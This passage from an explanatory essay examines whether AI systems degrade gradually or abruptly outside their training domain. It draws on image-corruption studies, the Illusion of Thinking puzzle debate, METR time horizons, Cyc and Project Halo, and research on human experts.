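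The human baseline for these games is also open to interpretation. ARC Prize reports that people can solve all of them, while OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public set. Both can be true, because the score depends partly on how many moves a player needs, and ARC Prize's claim doesn't require any one person to solve every game.

Testers measuring a competence curve should use the same set-up at every distance from the domain, preferably the one users will have. Even the slope of the curve may depend on the choice of set-up. A harness that discards a model's reasoning might do little harm on a familiar task, where the model has almost nothing to learn, but a great deal on an unfamiliar one. Testers could not then tell from a single curve how much of the decline was due to the model and how much to the harness, and would have to measure the whole curve again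 with a different harness.

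## Whether competence falls abruptly or gradually in practice

In 2020 Lohn doubted that learned systems are brittle. He argued that neural networks make many mistakes even inside their domain, and that outside it they get worse only gradually, sometimes at a rate comparable to people's. If he is right, the abrupt loss of competence at the edge of a domain is a feature of hand-written rules, and learned systems may already degrade gracefully without a fallback or a rule for abstaining.

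### Five networks and ten kinds of damage

Lohn picked 1,000 ImageNet photographs at random and altered them in ten ways: three kinds of blur, three kinds of random noise, darkening, brightening, one large square over part of the picture, and many small patches scattered across it. He applied each alteration at ten strengths. He then ran five existing networks (VGG-16, VGG-19, InceptionV3, Xception and ResNet-50), without retraining them, on the altered photographs. The networks' training had included rotated, rescaled and recoloured pictures, but none of these alterations.

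The test produced ten curves for each network, and their shapes varied. Under Gaussian blur, accuracy fell in roughly a straight line, then levelled off far above random guessing. Scattered patches also caused a steady fall that later flattened, while other alterations caused more sudden losses. For darkening and brightening, the shape also depended on the network. Inception did badly on both, while Xception, a closely related design, behaved more like ResNet-50.

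The slopes depend partly on the ranges Lohn chose. He usually set the maximum strength at a level that would give people serious trouble without making the picture unrecognisable. For two kinds of noise he used a milder range, because the networks struggled with them more than people did. Those curves therefore look gentler than they would if he had extended the range to the point where people struggle too.

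He had no human baseline for the photographs. He wrote that testing whether the networks were more brittle than people would take a large study with human participants, and he did not run one because nobody had designed these networks to cope with unfamiliar input. He cited earlier work by Geirhos and colleagues, in which people did better than networks on most manipulations, though not always clearly. His curves show that the networks' accuracy often fell over several steps, but not whether people's accuracy would have fallen more slowly.

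A more serious limitation is that every altered photograph still showed an object the networks had been trained to name. Blur makes the right answer harder to find, but the island program has no right answer to give for the viper from the shipping container. A gradual decline under blur is therefore little reason to expect a gradual decline when a system is given a new kind of thing.

The networks are also old. They date from 2014 to 2016, so their exact slopes are now mainly of historical interest.

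### Speech recognition and human listeners

For speech, Lohn compared people with Deep Speech 2, a program from 2015, using its developers' tests of both on ten collections of recordings. The table gives simple averages of the word error rates he reports, which are the percentages of words each got wrong.

| Kind of speech | Collections | Deep Speech 2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read aloud | 4 | 6.4% | 7.9% |
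| Accented | 4 | 16.0% | 12.0% |
| Noisy | 2 | 32.1% | 21.6% |

The program did better than people on three of the four collections of read speech and almost exactly as well on the fourth. People did better on all six accented and noisy collections. The program's error rate was about 26 percentage points higher on noisy speech than on read speech, while people's was about 14 points higher.

Lohn concluded that the program was less robust than people, but that its decline was gradual and comparable in size to theirs. "Comparable" seems generous, because the program's loss was nearly twice as large. At least for this program, the figures fit Lenat and Feigenbaum's claim that people decline more gently.

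The results from these collections do not show whether the program's decline was gradual, because the collections differ in kind and do not form a series of steps away from the training data. Noise might have raised the error rate gradually, or only after reaching a certain volume. To find out, testers would have to play the same recordings with increasing levels of noise.

### Drift towards a constant answer

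A system's confidence can decline gradually even where its accuracy does not. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs become less familiar, a network's predictions often move towards the same answer regardless of the input. This answer is usually close to the best one the network could give without looking at the input at all, which they call the optimal constant solution:

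constant answer = the value of c that minimises (1/N) × Σ L(c, yᵢ)

Here y₁ to y_N are the correct answers in the training data and L is the training loss. For a standard classifier, c is the share of each class in the training data. If the island program learned from equal numbers of photographs of twenty species, its constant answer would give each species 5%. For a network that predicts a number with an uncertainty, c is the average and overall spread of the training answers. This is close to TrustMix's default fallback, except that the network reaches it without help.

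Kang and colleagues looked for this drift in images and text, using three different loss functions. To measure how unfamiliar each test collection was, they trained a small model to tell it apart from the training collection. The score was 0.5 if the model could not tell them apart and 1 if it separated them perfectly. The higher a collection's score, the closer the networks' predictions generally were to the constant answer. In networks that also predicted their own uncertainty, that uncertainty increased, as it should.

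Kang and colleagues attribute this to how the network's layers process unfamiliar inputs. Each layer multiplies its input features by weights and adds a constant, called a bias. Training adjusts the weights to respond to the few patterns that matter for familiar inputs. Suppose a layer has two features and calculates 2 × first feature + 0 × second feature + 0.5. A familiar input with features (3, 0) gives 6.5. An unfamiliar one with features (0, 3) gives only the bias, 0.5, because the second feature's weight is zero. In a deep network, the input's contribution can shrink this way at layer after layer, until the output depends almost entirely on the biases. The researchers measured this shrinkage in trained networks and found that the output from the biases alone was close to the optimal constant solution.

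The constant answer is cautious only if the training data make it so. If 90% of the island's training photographs had shown harmless snakes, a network that had drifted all the way to the constant answer would give every unfamiliar snake a 90% chance of being harmless.

Designers can choose a training task for which the constant answer is safe. In one experiment, researchers trained a network to predict the reward for each action: 1 point for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any particular class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. A network that drifts towards these averages will abstain, since 0 is better than −3.5. This network did abstain more often as the images became less familiar, and it earned more than an ordinary classifier, which almost never abstained. The researchers did not claim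 their method was the best available.

### Why other networks stay confident

This drift is compatible with the straight-line extrapolation that Ziomek and colleagues gave as a reason for TrustMix. The two seem to conflict, but an input can be far away in different senses.

Suppose a network predicts a snake's weight from its length alone, and its training data contain snakes up to one metre long. A longer snake is a larger input, which produces a stronger response from the network's weights, so the prediction keeps rising. A photograph's pixels cannot go beyond black and white, so a strange photograph usually contains a new pattern, and the network's weights may barely respond to it. Kang and colleagues restrict their claim to inputs with many dimensions, such as images and text, and their mathematical analysis assumes inputs of limited size.

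Even for images, the drift is only a tendency. It did not occur for adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead the network, and it can be too weak to help. Kang and colleagues included face photographs from the UTK-Face collection in their tests, but when Ziomek and colleagues ran an unmodified network on corrupted photographs from the same collection, it still made very confident errors. The two teams trained different networks, but evidently a designer cannot assume that the drift will be large enough.

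Like TrustMix's gate, the drift is probably least useful just outside the domain, because a foreign viper that closely resembles a local one has the same patterns that the weights respond to.

### The Illusion of Thinking

The claim that learned systems decline gradually met its best-known challenge in June 2025, when researchers at Apple reported that language models collapsed on hard puzzles. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, studied reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. They chose puzzles because they could make them harder in small steps without changing the rules:

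- Tower of Hanoi has disks of different sizes stacked on one of three pegs. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- Checker Jumping has n red and n blue checkers on either side of an empty space, and they must swap sides in at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there.
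- Blocks World asks for a rearrangement of stacked blocks.

The researchers ran each model 25 times at each puzzle size and checked every move with a simulator. On small puzzles, models without extended reasoning did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning was nearly perfect with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight disks.

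The amount of reasoning increased with the size of the puzzle, then fell near the point of collapse, although the models had room to write much more. Models that were given the algorithm and only had to follow its steps failed at about the same puzzle size as before.

### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that these results came mainly from the design of the experiment. Lawsen correctly pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, and that the original tests had counted these impossible puzzles as failures by the models. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues kept only the cases with fewer than six pairs. They maintained that their conclusion still held because most models failed with three pairs, which needs only 11 crossings.

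The objection about output length is weaker. Lawsen estimates that a model needs about 10 tokens (pieces of text) for each move. A full list for 12 disks therefore takes about 41,000 tokens, which fits within the 64,000-token limit, while a list for 13 disks does not fit. But the collapse came at around eight disks, for which the list takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this gap and suggests that the models cut their answers short unnecessarily, citing one output that described the pattern and then stopped to avoid being too long. Stopping early could explain an incomplete list but not an illegal move, and Shojaee and colleagues found that the first error with eight disks typically came at around move 40 of 255.

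Lawsen also asked several models for a short program to print the solution for 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy from a small number of trials. This shows that the models could produce the algorithm. The Apple researchers answered that solutions to these puzzles are common in training data, and that they wanted to know whether a model could carry out the steps itself.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). To avoid long answers, they asked for only a few moves at a time and gave the model the resulting position before each new request. It still began to fail at the Tower of Hanoi with around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they had trouble with as few as four disks, often moving back and forth indefinitely without breaking a rule.

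The results on River Crossing were very different once every puzzle had a solution. The model reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where very few sequences of crossings work. A larger puzzle is therefore not necessarily harder, and plotting performance against the number of pairs would be misleading.

### Small errors over many moves

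A sudden collapse in solved puzzles does not require a sudden change in the model. If it gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of completing L moves without an error is:

P(success) = pᴸ

Suppose p is 0.99 at every size of puzzle.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
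| 9 | 511 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

The model's success rate falls almost to zero between six disks and nine, although its accuracy on each move does not change. The drop is steep because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Plotted against the number of moves, the decline is smooth, with the chance of success halving about every 69 moves.

Shojaee and colleagues tested a related explanation. Language models normally pick each token partly at random, so a long answer gives them more chances to pick a bad one. DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when the researchers removed the randomness, so random choice can't be the whole cause. But a model can also make mistakes without randomness, and those accumulate in the same way.

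*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) offers better evidence that length alone can make accuracy collapse. Its experiment kept the puzzle at ten disks and varied how many of the opening moves the model had to write. The prompt supplied the algorithm, and random labels on the disks prevented the model from reciting a memorised answer. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed more than 100 correct moves with ten disks, but made its first mistake before move 50 with twelve. A constant risk of error per move does not fully explain this difference, because something about the larger puzzle made the early moves harder too.

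How much the collapse matters depends on whether anyone can check the work as it proceeds. A system with an 8% chance of making 255 correct moves in a row is almost useless to someone who needs all 255, but it might be very useful if a simple program could reject each illegal move and make the system try again.

### Tests on newer models

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) extended the puzzle tests to nine tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping and River Crossing, and to newer models such as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. They report that accuracy was high on easy puzzles but fell rapidly, and often abruptly, as the puzzles grew. The drop was frequently more than 50%, and the puzzle size at which it occurred differed from task to task. Longer reasoning did not reliably help, and improvement on one family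 of puzzles did not carry over to others.

Two steps in their argument are doubtful. They define the collapse threshold as the size at which accuracy falls fastest, but every declining curve has a steepest point. By that definition, even Ramp, the system in the last section that never lost more than 25 points in one step, would have a threshold. They also expect genuine reasoning to degrade gradually and shallow pattern-matching to collapse. But by their own formula, pᴸ, a system that follows the correct method with rare slips would collapse too, so an abrupt fall is not good evidence about which kind of processing caused it.

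A different task separates the difficulty of a long calculation from the difficulty of writing it out. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) tested models on a hidden rule made of many terms, each of which could flip the output between 0 and 1. The model received the known terms and 32 examples, and had to identify which of 220 possible combinations of three inputs formed the next term. It first had to cancel out the effect of every known term. The answer was short, so output limits were not an obvious obstacle, but the calculation grew with the number of known terms. The table shows how often GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 were right, with and without the ability to run code.

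| Known terms | Sol, no code | Opus, no code | Sol, with code | Opus, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

Without code, both models were close to random guessing at 255 terms, but with code their performance hardly declined. The test covered only three depths, so the results do not show how suddenly success disappeared between 15 and 127 terms.

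They also checked whether writing a program helped by itself. Two smaller models solved one step with code, then attempted the next with the working program still in view but no way to run it. Both scored below 1%, even with three chances to revise their answers, because they lacked a reliable way to carry out the calculation.

This supports both sides of the earlier dispute. Answer length alone does not explain the collapse, as the Apple researchers argued, since models from 2026 also collapse on a task with short answers. But the same models can succeed when allowed to write the solution as a program, which supports Lawsen.

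### The slope of METR's time horizons

Puzzles are a narrow test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses tasks such as programming problems and measures each task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. On its original set of tasks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing a task 4 hours 49 minutes long and an 80% chance of completing one 27 minutes long.

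These two figures are enough to work out a slope. METR fits a logistic curve, on which the odds of success, p / (1 − p), change by the same factor with each doubling of task length. The odds are 4 at 27 minutes and 1 at 289 minutes. The longer task is 10.7 times the length of the shorter one, or 3.42 doublings, so the factor is:

(1/4)^(1/3.42) ≈ 0.67

Each doubling of length therefore cuts the odds by about a third. The curve gives these chances of success:

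| Task length for a skilled person | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 2 hours | 63% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 9 hours 38 minutes | 40% |
| 19 hours 16 minutes | 31% |

This decline is gradual and begins early. By extrapolation, the model would reach 95% only on tasks of about two minutes, so there is no plateau of near-perfect performance. However, a logistic curve is smooth whatever the data, so the fit alone cannot rule out a sudden drop at some task length.

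The slope in METR's figures also shows how performance changes with task difficulty, not how the model would perform on tasks of the same length in an unfamiliar field.

METR's figures suggest that a constant risk of error is too simple an assumption for these tasks. If the model had the same small chance of failing every minute, and a 50% chance of finishing a 289-minute task, it should have an 80% chance of finishing a task of about 93 minutes. METR's figure is 27 minutes. One likely reason is that tasks of the same length vary widely in how well they suit the model, so it fails some short ones and completes some long ones.

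### Uneven competence

Averaging over tasks can hide sudden failures, just as averaging over kinds of change can. Suppose a system attempts 100 tasks that each take a person about five hours, and half of its attempts succeed. It might have an even chance on every task, or it might always complete 50 of them and never complete the other 50. A user who can recognise a correct result should retry failed tasks in the first case but not in the second. With three independent attempts at each task, the first system would succeed at least once on an average of 87.5% of tasks, while the second would still complete only 50%. Testers can distinguish the two cases by running each task several times and reporting its results separately.

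*Think Fast* (2026) shows that recent models perform unevenly when they must answer without writing out their reasoning. On six sets of puzzles and similar problems, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 100% on one and 0% on two others. The average across the six sets rose slightly from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 to 4.7 (39.0%, 40.3% and 40.7%), but on one set the scores were 5%, 15% and 0%. A user who relied on the average would have expected the newest version to do at least as well on that set as the one before.

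Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to general ability in *A Definition of AGI*. They divided it into ten equally weighted abilities, based on a theory of human intelligence, and called the profile of current models "jagged". GPT-5 scored more than twice as high as GPT-4 overall, but scored zero for storing new long-term memories. With equal weights, a system could score 90% while lacking one of the ten abilities entirely, and it would fail every time at a job that depended on that ability.

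Uneven competence also makes it hard to say where a system's domain ends. Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete a 31-move Tower of Hanoi but not an 11-move River Crossing. They suggested that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the model's training data may have included few of them. If so, some of the failures that seem to be caused by complexity are caused by unfamiliarity, and the number of moves is a poor guide to how complex or how familiar a puzzle is.

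People make this problem worse by judging a system as they would a colleague. A doctor who can identify a rare snake can almost certainly identify a common one, so an examiner can learn a lot from a few hard questions. The same inference is unsafe for a model that can solve a river-crossing puzzle with 100 pairs but has trouble with five. An organisation that wants to use such a system has to test it on the particular tasks it will perform, including the easy ones.

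## Whether general knowledge helps outside the domain

An organisation cannot test a system on tasks that nobody has foreseen. The Breadth Hypothesis predicts that general knowledge will help with such tasks. The fairest test of this would take two systems with the same specialised knowledge, add general knowledge to only one, and test both on cases their builders never considered. The existing evidence, from hand-built knowledge bases, broadly trained networks and human experts, is less controlled.

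### Pratt's visit to Cyc

Lenat and colleagues had said that Cyc's performance would test their ideas about analogy. In 1994 Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, questioned the program. According to Stanford Magazine, he was one of the few independent experts to do so. After a short session he concluded that both its knowledge and its reasoning fell short of the claims made for it.

*Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine*, a later mailing-list post, reports second-hand that Pratt had prepared a list of questions but the session hardly reached them. The post's writer thought that in 1994 Cyc had about a third of the 1.4 million assertions it had later, but doubted that three times the coverage would have changed what Pratt saw.

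A stranger's questions are a good test of general knowledge because the builders cannot prepare for them. But this was one short session and most of the questions went unasked, so it cannot be scored. Cyc also wasn't doing a specialised task that day from which it could fall back on general knowledge. The visit therefore suggests that the lower layers of the hierarchy were not ready in 1994, but it doesn't show whether they would have helped an expert system degrade more gracefully if they had been.

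Cyc kept growing, and Brachman and Levesque report that by 2019 it had more than 1,100 specialised reasoning procedures and millions of pieces of knowledge. They still judged that this line of work had not produced a robust system with general common sense. Their judgment is an informed opinion about the whole field, not a measurement of Cyc.

### How much knowledge engineers could reuse

General knowledge might also save engineers work when they build a system for a new field. DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested this in the late 1990s with a programme that aimed to let engineers assemble new knowledge bases from a library of reusable parts (Cohen, Schrag and colleagues, 1998, *The DARPA High-Performance Knowledge Bases Project*).

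Cohen, Chaudhri and colleagues (1999), in *Does Prior Knowledge Facilitate the Development of Knowledge-Based Systems?*, studied the programme's first year. They found that some kinds of prior knowledge helped more than others. Their measure of reuse is a simple fraction. If a new task needs n terms or statements, and engineers can take k of them from an existing knowledge base, then:

reuse = k / n

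In *Ontology Construction Tool Kit*, Chaudhri, Lowrance and colleagues (2000) applied this measure to their own work at the research institute SRI. They were building a system to answer analysts' questions about international crises, such as what risks Iran might face if it sponsored a terrorist attack in Saudi Arabia. They started from a general "upper ontology", a hierarchy of about 3,000 basic concepts derived largely from Cyc, which was not designed for analyzing crises.

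The upper ontology supplied about 16% of what was needed to build the new knowledge base. The knowledge base from the end of the first year supplied 21%, and the one from just before testing supplied 62%. These figures come from the paper's table, but its text gives 15%, 35% and 80%, so only the figure for the upper ontology is reasonably firm. Of the statements the system used to answer questions, 8% came from the upper ontology.

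Coverage varied widely between subjects, which the averages don't show. The upper ontology had every concept the team needed for time and for paths such as pipelines. It had "borders with" but not "eastern" or "western". Ballistic missiles were also missing, so the engineers added missiles as a kind of weapon, a concept the ontology already had. General knowledge thus covered the framework of a question much better than its subject matter.

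Even 8% could matter, because a single statement about causes or time might be needed for hundreds of answers. The engineers would have had to delete the general statements and count how many answers were lost to find out.

The more serious difficulty is that people, rather than the program, fell back on general knowledge. The engineers studied the upper ontology, translated it into their own format, chose the parts they wanted and rewrote some of them. They initially took 446 of the 16,434 statements, and eventually 2,544. The Breadth Hypothesis requires a program to find the relevant general knowledge by itself while it is working on a case. High reuse by engineers would show that the knowledge was useful, but not that a program could find it.

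### Questions the builders had not seen

The programme's organisers released a crisis scenario months before testing and sample questions a few weeks before. They then tested the systems on 110 questions the teams had not seen, gave the teams four days to make improvements, and tested the systems again on the same questions. They also used another batch of similar questions to check whether the improvements were general or had only fixed particular answers. Later they widened the scenario and repeated the process.

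This design is good for separating general competence from preparation, but it is limited because the teams knew the question templates. An unseen question might involve a different country or action, but it seldom required a different kind of reasoning.

Even small changes to a question could make a method built for one template fail. Chaudhri and colleagues list ten versions of a question about the interests behind a decision, such as what typically leads a country to attack targets in another country. A person would probably see all ten as much the same question, but one pattern of reasoning suited only six of them. Of the other four, one asked about a military capability instead of an interest, one about a diplomatic reward, and one about a particular country. The fourth required the system to know who benefits economically from a pipeline and that enemies oppose each other's gains.

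### Project Halo

Project Halo came closer to a direct comparison because its three teams started with very different amounts of general knowledge. The company Vulcan sponsored the project to test how well hand-built systems could answer new science questions. Each team had four months to encode 70 pages of a chemistry textbook, with 50 sample questions as a guide. The systems then took an exam of 100 new questions modelled on the Advanced Placement (AP) test, which American students take for university credit.

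| Team | General knowledge at the start | Help from chemists | Multiple-choice answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycorp, the company behind Cyc | About 14,000 concepts from Cyc | None | Slightly over 50% |
| SRI | A library of generic objects, events and roles | Four chemists | About 70% |
| Ontoprise | None | None | About 70% |

Three chemistry professors marked the answers. Most of them gave each system more than 40% for correctness overall, comparable to a 3 on the test's five-point scale, on which human candidates averaged 2.82. SRI scored slightly higher than Ontoprise, which scored slightly higher than Cycorp.

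The most relevant part was a set of 25 free-form questions the organisers had designed to go somewhat beyond the syllabus. Some called for limited common sense, such as one asking why tap water conducts electricity well although pure water does not. The organisers wanted to see whether the extra knowledge available to SRI and Cycorp would help here.

SRI did markedly better than the others on this part, but Cycorp did not, which surprised the organisers. Cycorp's knowledge base was about a hundred times the size of either rival's, but the team could not show any measurable benefit from the extra knowledge.

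This is evidence against the idea that more general knowledge is enough on its own. It is weaker evidence against the Breadth Hypothesis, because the teams differed in other ways. SRI's lead may owe more to its chemists than to its library. Cycorp also lost marks on multiple-choice questions because of its strategy. When its system could not prove one choice correct, it tried to rule out the others and sometimes returned several letters, for which the professors gave no credit. Cycorp had a slight lead on the longer quantitative questions, where this strategy played no part. The organisers suggested that its engineers may not have had enough time to make use of Cyc's knowledge.

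The teams behind all three systems also had two weeks to translate the examination from English into their formal languages. A committee checked that the translations neither added nor omitted information, but people still decided which of the system's concepts each question was about, which is the step that matters most at the edge of a domain.

### Why the Halo systems failed

The teams agreed on a classification of possible failures beforehand and analysed every lost mark afterwards. A common problem was how they had represented the chemistry. They had encoded something incorrectly, overlooked an assumption behind a rule, or described a concept at the wrong level of generality.

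A question that all three systems failed shows how an overlooked assumption can matter. It asked for the pH of a very dilute solution of phenol, a weak acid, and then whether the result was acceptable. The usual shortcut multiplies the acid's strength, Ka, by its concentration, C, and takes the square root to find the concentration of hydrogen ions:

[H⁺] ≈ √(Ka × C) = √(1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻⁸

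That corresponds to a pH of about 7.4. But a pH above 7 is alkaline, and adding an acid to pure water cannot make it alkaline. The shortcut ignores the hydrogen ions that come from the water itself. These are normally too few to matter, but here they outnumber the ones from the acid. Including them through the constant for water, Kw, gives:

[H⁺] ≈ √(Ka × C + Kw) = √(1.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ + 10⁻¹⁴) ≈ 1.06 × 10⁻⁷

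The pH is then about 6.97, which is very slightly acidic, as it should be.

The shortcut is specialised knowledge that has stopped applying, and nothing in the formula shows this. Two pieces of more general knowledge would help. The fact that an acid cannot have this effect would expose the error, and the more complete theory would correct it. A system with only the first could at least decline to answer.

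On two other questions, the systems had the necessary facts but no procedure for using them. One was to explain the difference between the 3 in HNO₃ and a 3 placed in front of the formula. None of the three systems had a method for comparing two things and describing how they differ. Brachman and Levesque complained about this gap between storing knowledge and using it.

Ontoprise's preparation suggests another reason for caution. Its engineers first encoded the textbook without looking at the sample questions, and the system could handle only about 30% of them. They then refined it against those questions until it could handle about 70%. Much of the gain may have come from extending the system's domain to cover the sample questions, rather than from better general competence.

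### Broad training and specialised training

Engineers no longer have to write general knowledge down by hand. They can train a network on a very broad collection of material (pretraining) and then train it further on a narrow task (fine-tuning). Pretraining corresponds only roughly to Lenat's lower layers, because nobody has arranged the network's knowledge from specialised to general, and fine-tuning can overwrite the general part.

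Kumar and colleagues reported in 2022 that fine-tuning can improve a network's results inside the domain while making them worse outside it. An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a program identifies vipers from three features: a broad head, slit pupils, and sand in the background. Each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The program calls a snake a viper if the snake's score is above zero.

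- The general version scores 2 × head + 1 × pupils − 1.5.
- The specialised version scores 1 × head + 1 × pupils + 4 × sand − 3.

The specialised version gives sand a large weight because the island's vipers live on the beach and their harmless mimic lives in the forest. Averaging the two versions' weights gives a third version, whose score is 1.5 × head + 1 × pupils + 2 × sand − 2.25.

| Snake | General score | Specialised score | Averaged score |
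|---|---|---|---|
| Local viper on sand, slit pupils | 1.5 | 3 | 2.25 |
| Harmless mimic in the forest, round pupils | 0.5 (wrong) | −2 | −0.75 |
| Foreign viper on the dock, slit pupils | 1.5 | −1 (wrong) | 0.25 |

Fine-tuning corrected the error on the mimic, so the program is better on the island. But it now misses the viper from the shipping container because there is no sand on the dock. The general version identified that snake correctly, using knowledge that the program lost during fine-tuning. The averaged version identifies all three.

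In 2022, Wortsman and colleagues studied this kind of averaging, which combines the weights of specialised and general networks. Shi and colleagues' comparison found blended models that kept some advantage, which is tentative evidence in favour of averaging.

Averaging needs a decision about how much weight to give each version. If α is the share given to the specialised version, then:

averaged weights = (1 − α) × general weights + α × specialised weights

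In the example, the mimic's score falls below zero once α exceeds 0.2, and the foreign viper's once α exceeds 0.6. Any value between the two gives the right answer for all three snakes. But an engineer who has only island photographs will find that every value above 0.2 works perfectly, including 1, which discards the general version. The engineer can therefore use data from inside the domain to find the minimum specialisation needed, but not the point beyond which more specialisation causes errors outside the domain.

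Weight averaging is also more reliable in this example than in real networks. The example's score is a simple sum, so averaging the weights has the same effect as averaging the two scores. This is not true of deep networks, and averaging two separately trained ones may produce a network that works worse than either. If the foreign viper had round pupils, its features would match the mimic's, and no value of α could separate the two.

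Unlike TrustMix, an averaged network uses the same mixture for every case. It cannot change layers at the edge of the domain, but it also does not need to detect that edge.

Results from 2022 show that specialisation can have this drawback, but they don't show how large it is for current language models. Those models are also harder to test fairly, because their broad pretraining may have included information about the foreign viper.

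### Experts outside their field

Research on human experts only partly supports Lenat's claim that people fall back on general knowledge. In *Cognitive expertise research and knowledge engineering*, Bolger (1995) reviewed this research for builders of expert systems and warned that expert performance may not carry over even to a domain that looks similar.

Bolger describes experiments in which chess masters recognised familiar patterns of pieces after a very brief look, and suggests that grouping pieces into common configurations helps them do so. This skill works very well on positions that resemble ones the master has met before, but it depends on thousands of particular patterns, not on a general ability to remember or reason.

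Experts can also reason poorly when a task is unfamiliar in form, even though their general knowledge is the same. Bolger cites a review of 25 studies that found auditors and accountants making many of the errors psychologists had already seen in students. They were often overconfident, for example, and paid too little attention to how common a condition was. Many of these errors were smaller when the auditors had more experience or the experimenters used everyday tasks instead of artificial ones.

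Bolger considers unfamiliar laboratory tasks a flaw in research on expertise because they make experts look less capable than they are. Studies that use these tasks also happen to test experts outside their domain. They suggest that people also lose some competence there, but nobody designed them to measure how quickly it declines.

Schraagen (1993) studied experts who had to design experiments outside their own field. They could still apply their usual method but lacked the specific knowledge the new field required. For instance, an experienced researcher planning a study on an unfamiliar subject might still divide the problem into sensible parts and include a comparison group, but not know which measurement the specialists trust or which effect they have already ruled out.

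Producing a sound plan with gaps is a kind of graceful degradation, because such a plan is easier to repair than a muddled one. It supports the idea of a hierarchy in which general methods remain usable when specialised facts are missing. But a well-organised plan looks expert, so a reader may not realise that its content is weak. Anyone relying on the plan needs to know which parts they can still trust.

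People may also have an advantage in noticing that a case is unusual. Bolger discusses what the psychologist Paul Meehl called "broken-leg cues". A statistical model might predict a person's movements very well from their habits, but anyone who learned that the person had just broken a leg would disregard the prediction. Such facts are rare, so a model that has learned only from past cases may give them no weight. Studies of loan officers offer some evidence that people use them well.

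The broken leg is an everyday example of general knowledge overriding a specialised prediction. General knowledge helps here because the person sees both that the injury matters and what follows from it. People do not always do this, as the auditors' overconfidence shows, particularly when the unusual feature of a case is less obvious than a broken leg.

### Three explanations of the same benefit

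Suppose the island hospital adds general knowledge to its snake program and finds that the program makes fewer mistakes on foreign snakes. The improvement could have three different causes.

The program might be applying general principles to cases new to both it and its builders, as the Breadth Hypothesis predicts. Only this explanation gives a reason to expect general knowledge to help with other unforeseen cases.

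The added material might instead include those snakes. The hospital would then have enlarged the program's domain, as Ontoprise did when it refined its system against the sample questions. A larger domain is useful, but the program could fail just as suddenly at its new boundary.

Alternatively, the program may have become better at recognising that it cannot identify foreign snakes, without becoming any better at identifying them. A chemistry program could similarly use the fact that an acid cannot make water alkaline to recognise a wrong result, even if it could not correct the calculation. If so, a detector for cases the program cannot handle might provide the same benefit for much less work than a large store of general knowledge.

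An experiment could tell these apart by using invented snakes alongside real foreign ones. The experimenters would write the descriptions of the invented snakes after the builders had finished their work, so that no training material could contain them. Each description would include enough information to answer a question from general principles. For example, the description might state that a snake's venom stops blood from clotting, and the question might be which painkiller the doctor should avoid. A program that knows which painkillers also reduce clotting could work this out, although no table of snakes would contain the answer.

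The program would take the test with and without the general knowledge. It would have to answer every question in one version of the test and could decline to answer in another.

| Cause of the improvement | Real foreign snakes, must answer | Invented snakes, must answer | Invented snakes, may decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| General principles | More right answers | More right answers | More right answers |
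| Larger domain | More right answers | No change | No change |
| Better recognition of limits | No change | No change | Fewer wrong answers, but no more right ones |

The causes can also occur together. If general knowledge raised accuracy by 30 percentage points on real foreign snakes and by 10 on invented ones of similar difficulty, the larger domain would probably account for about 20 of the 30 points.

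A control is also necessary, since almost any extra material might help. The experimenters should give another copy of the program the same amount of extra specialised knowledge, such as more photographs of local snakes. They should also invent test cases at several distances from the domain. If the added general knowledge is truly general, it should help with cases well outside the original domain, though perhaps less as they become stranger.

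Hand-built systems allow a more precise check because they can record which statements they used for each answer. Experimenters could delete the general statements behind a correct answer and see whether the system still reached it. The nearest equivalent for a neural network is to retrain it without the relevant material, which takes far more computation.

Experimenters can make a person's specialised knowledge stop working, though they cannot remove the general knowledge. Frensch and Sternberg studied bridge players who faced changed rules. This design ensures that every player meets the same change at a known moment, without having practised for it. The results need careful interpretation because experts, like accurate networks, start at a higher level of performance and so can lose more.

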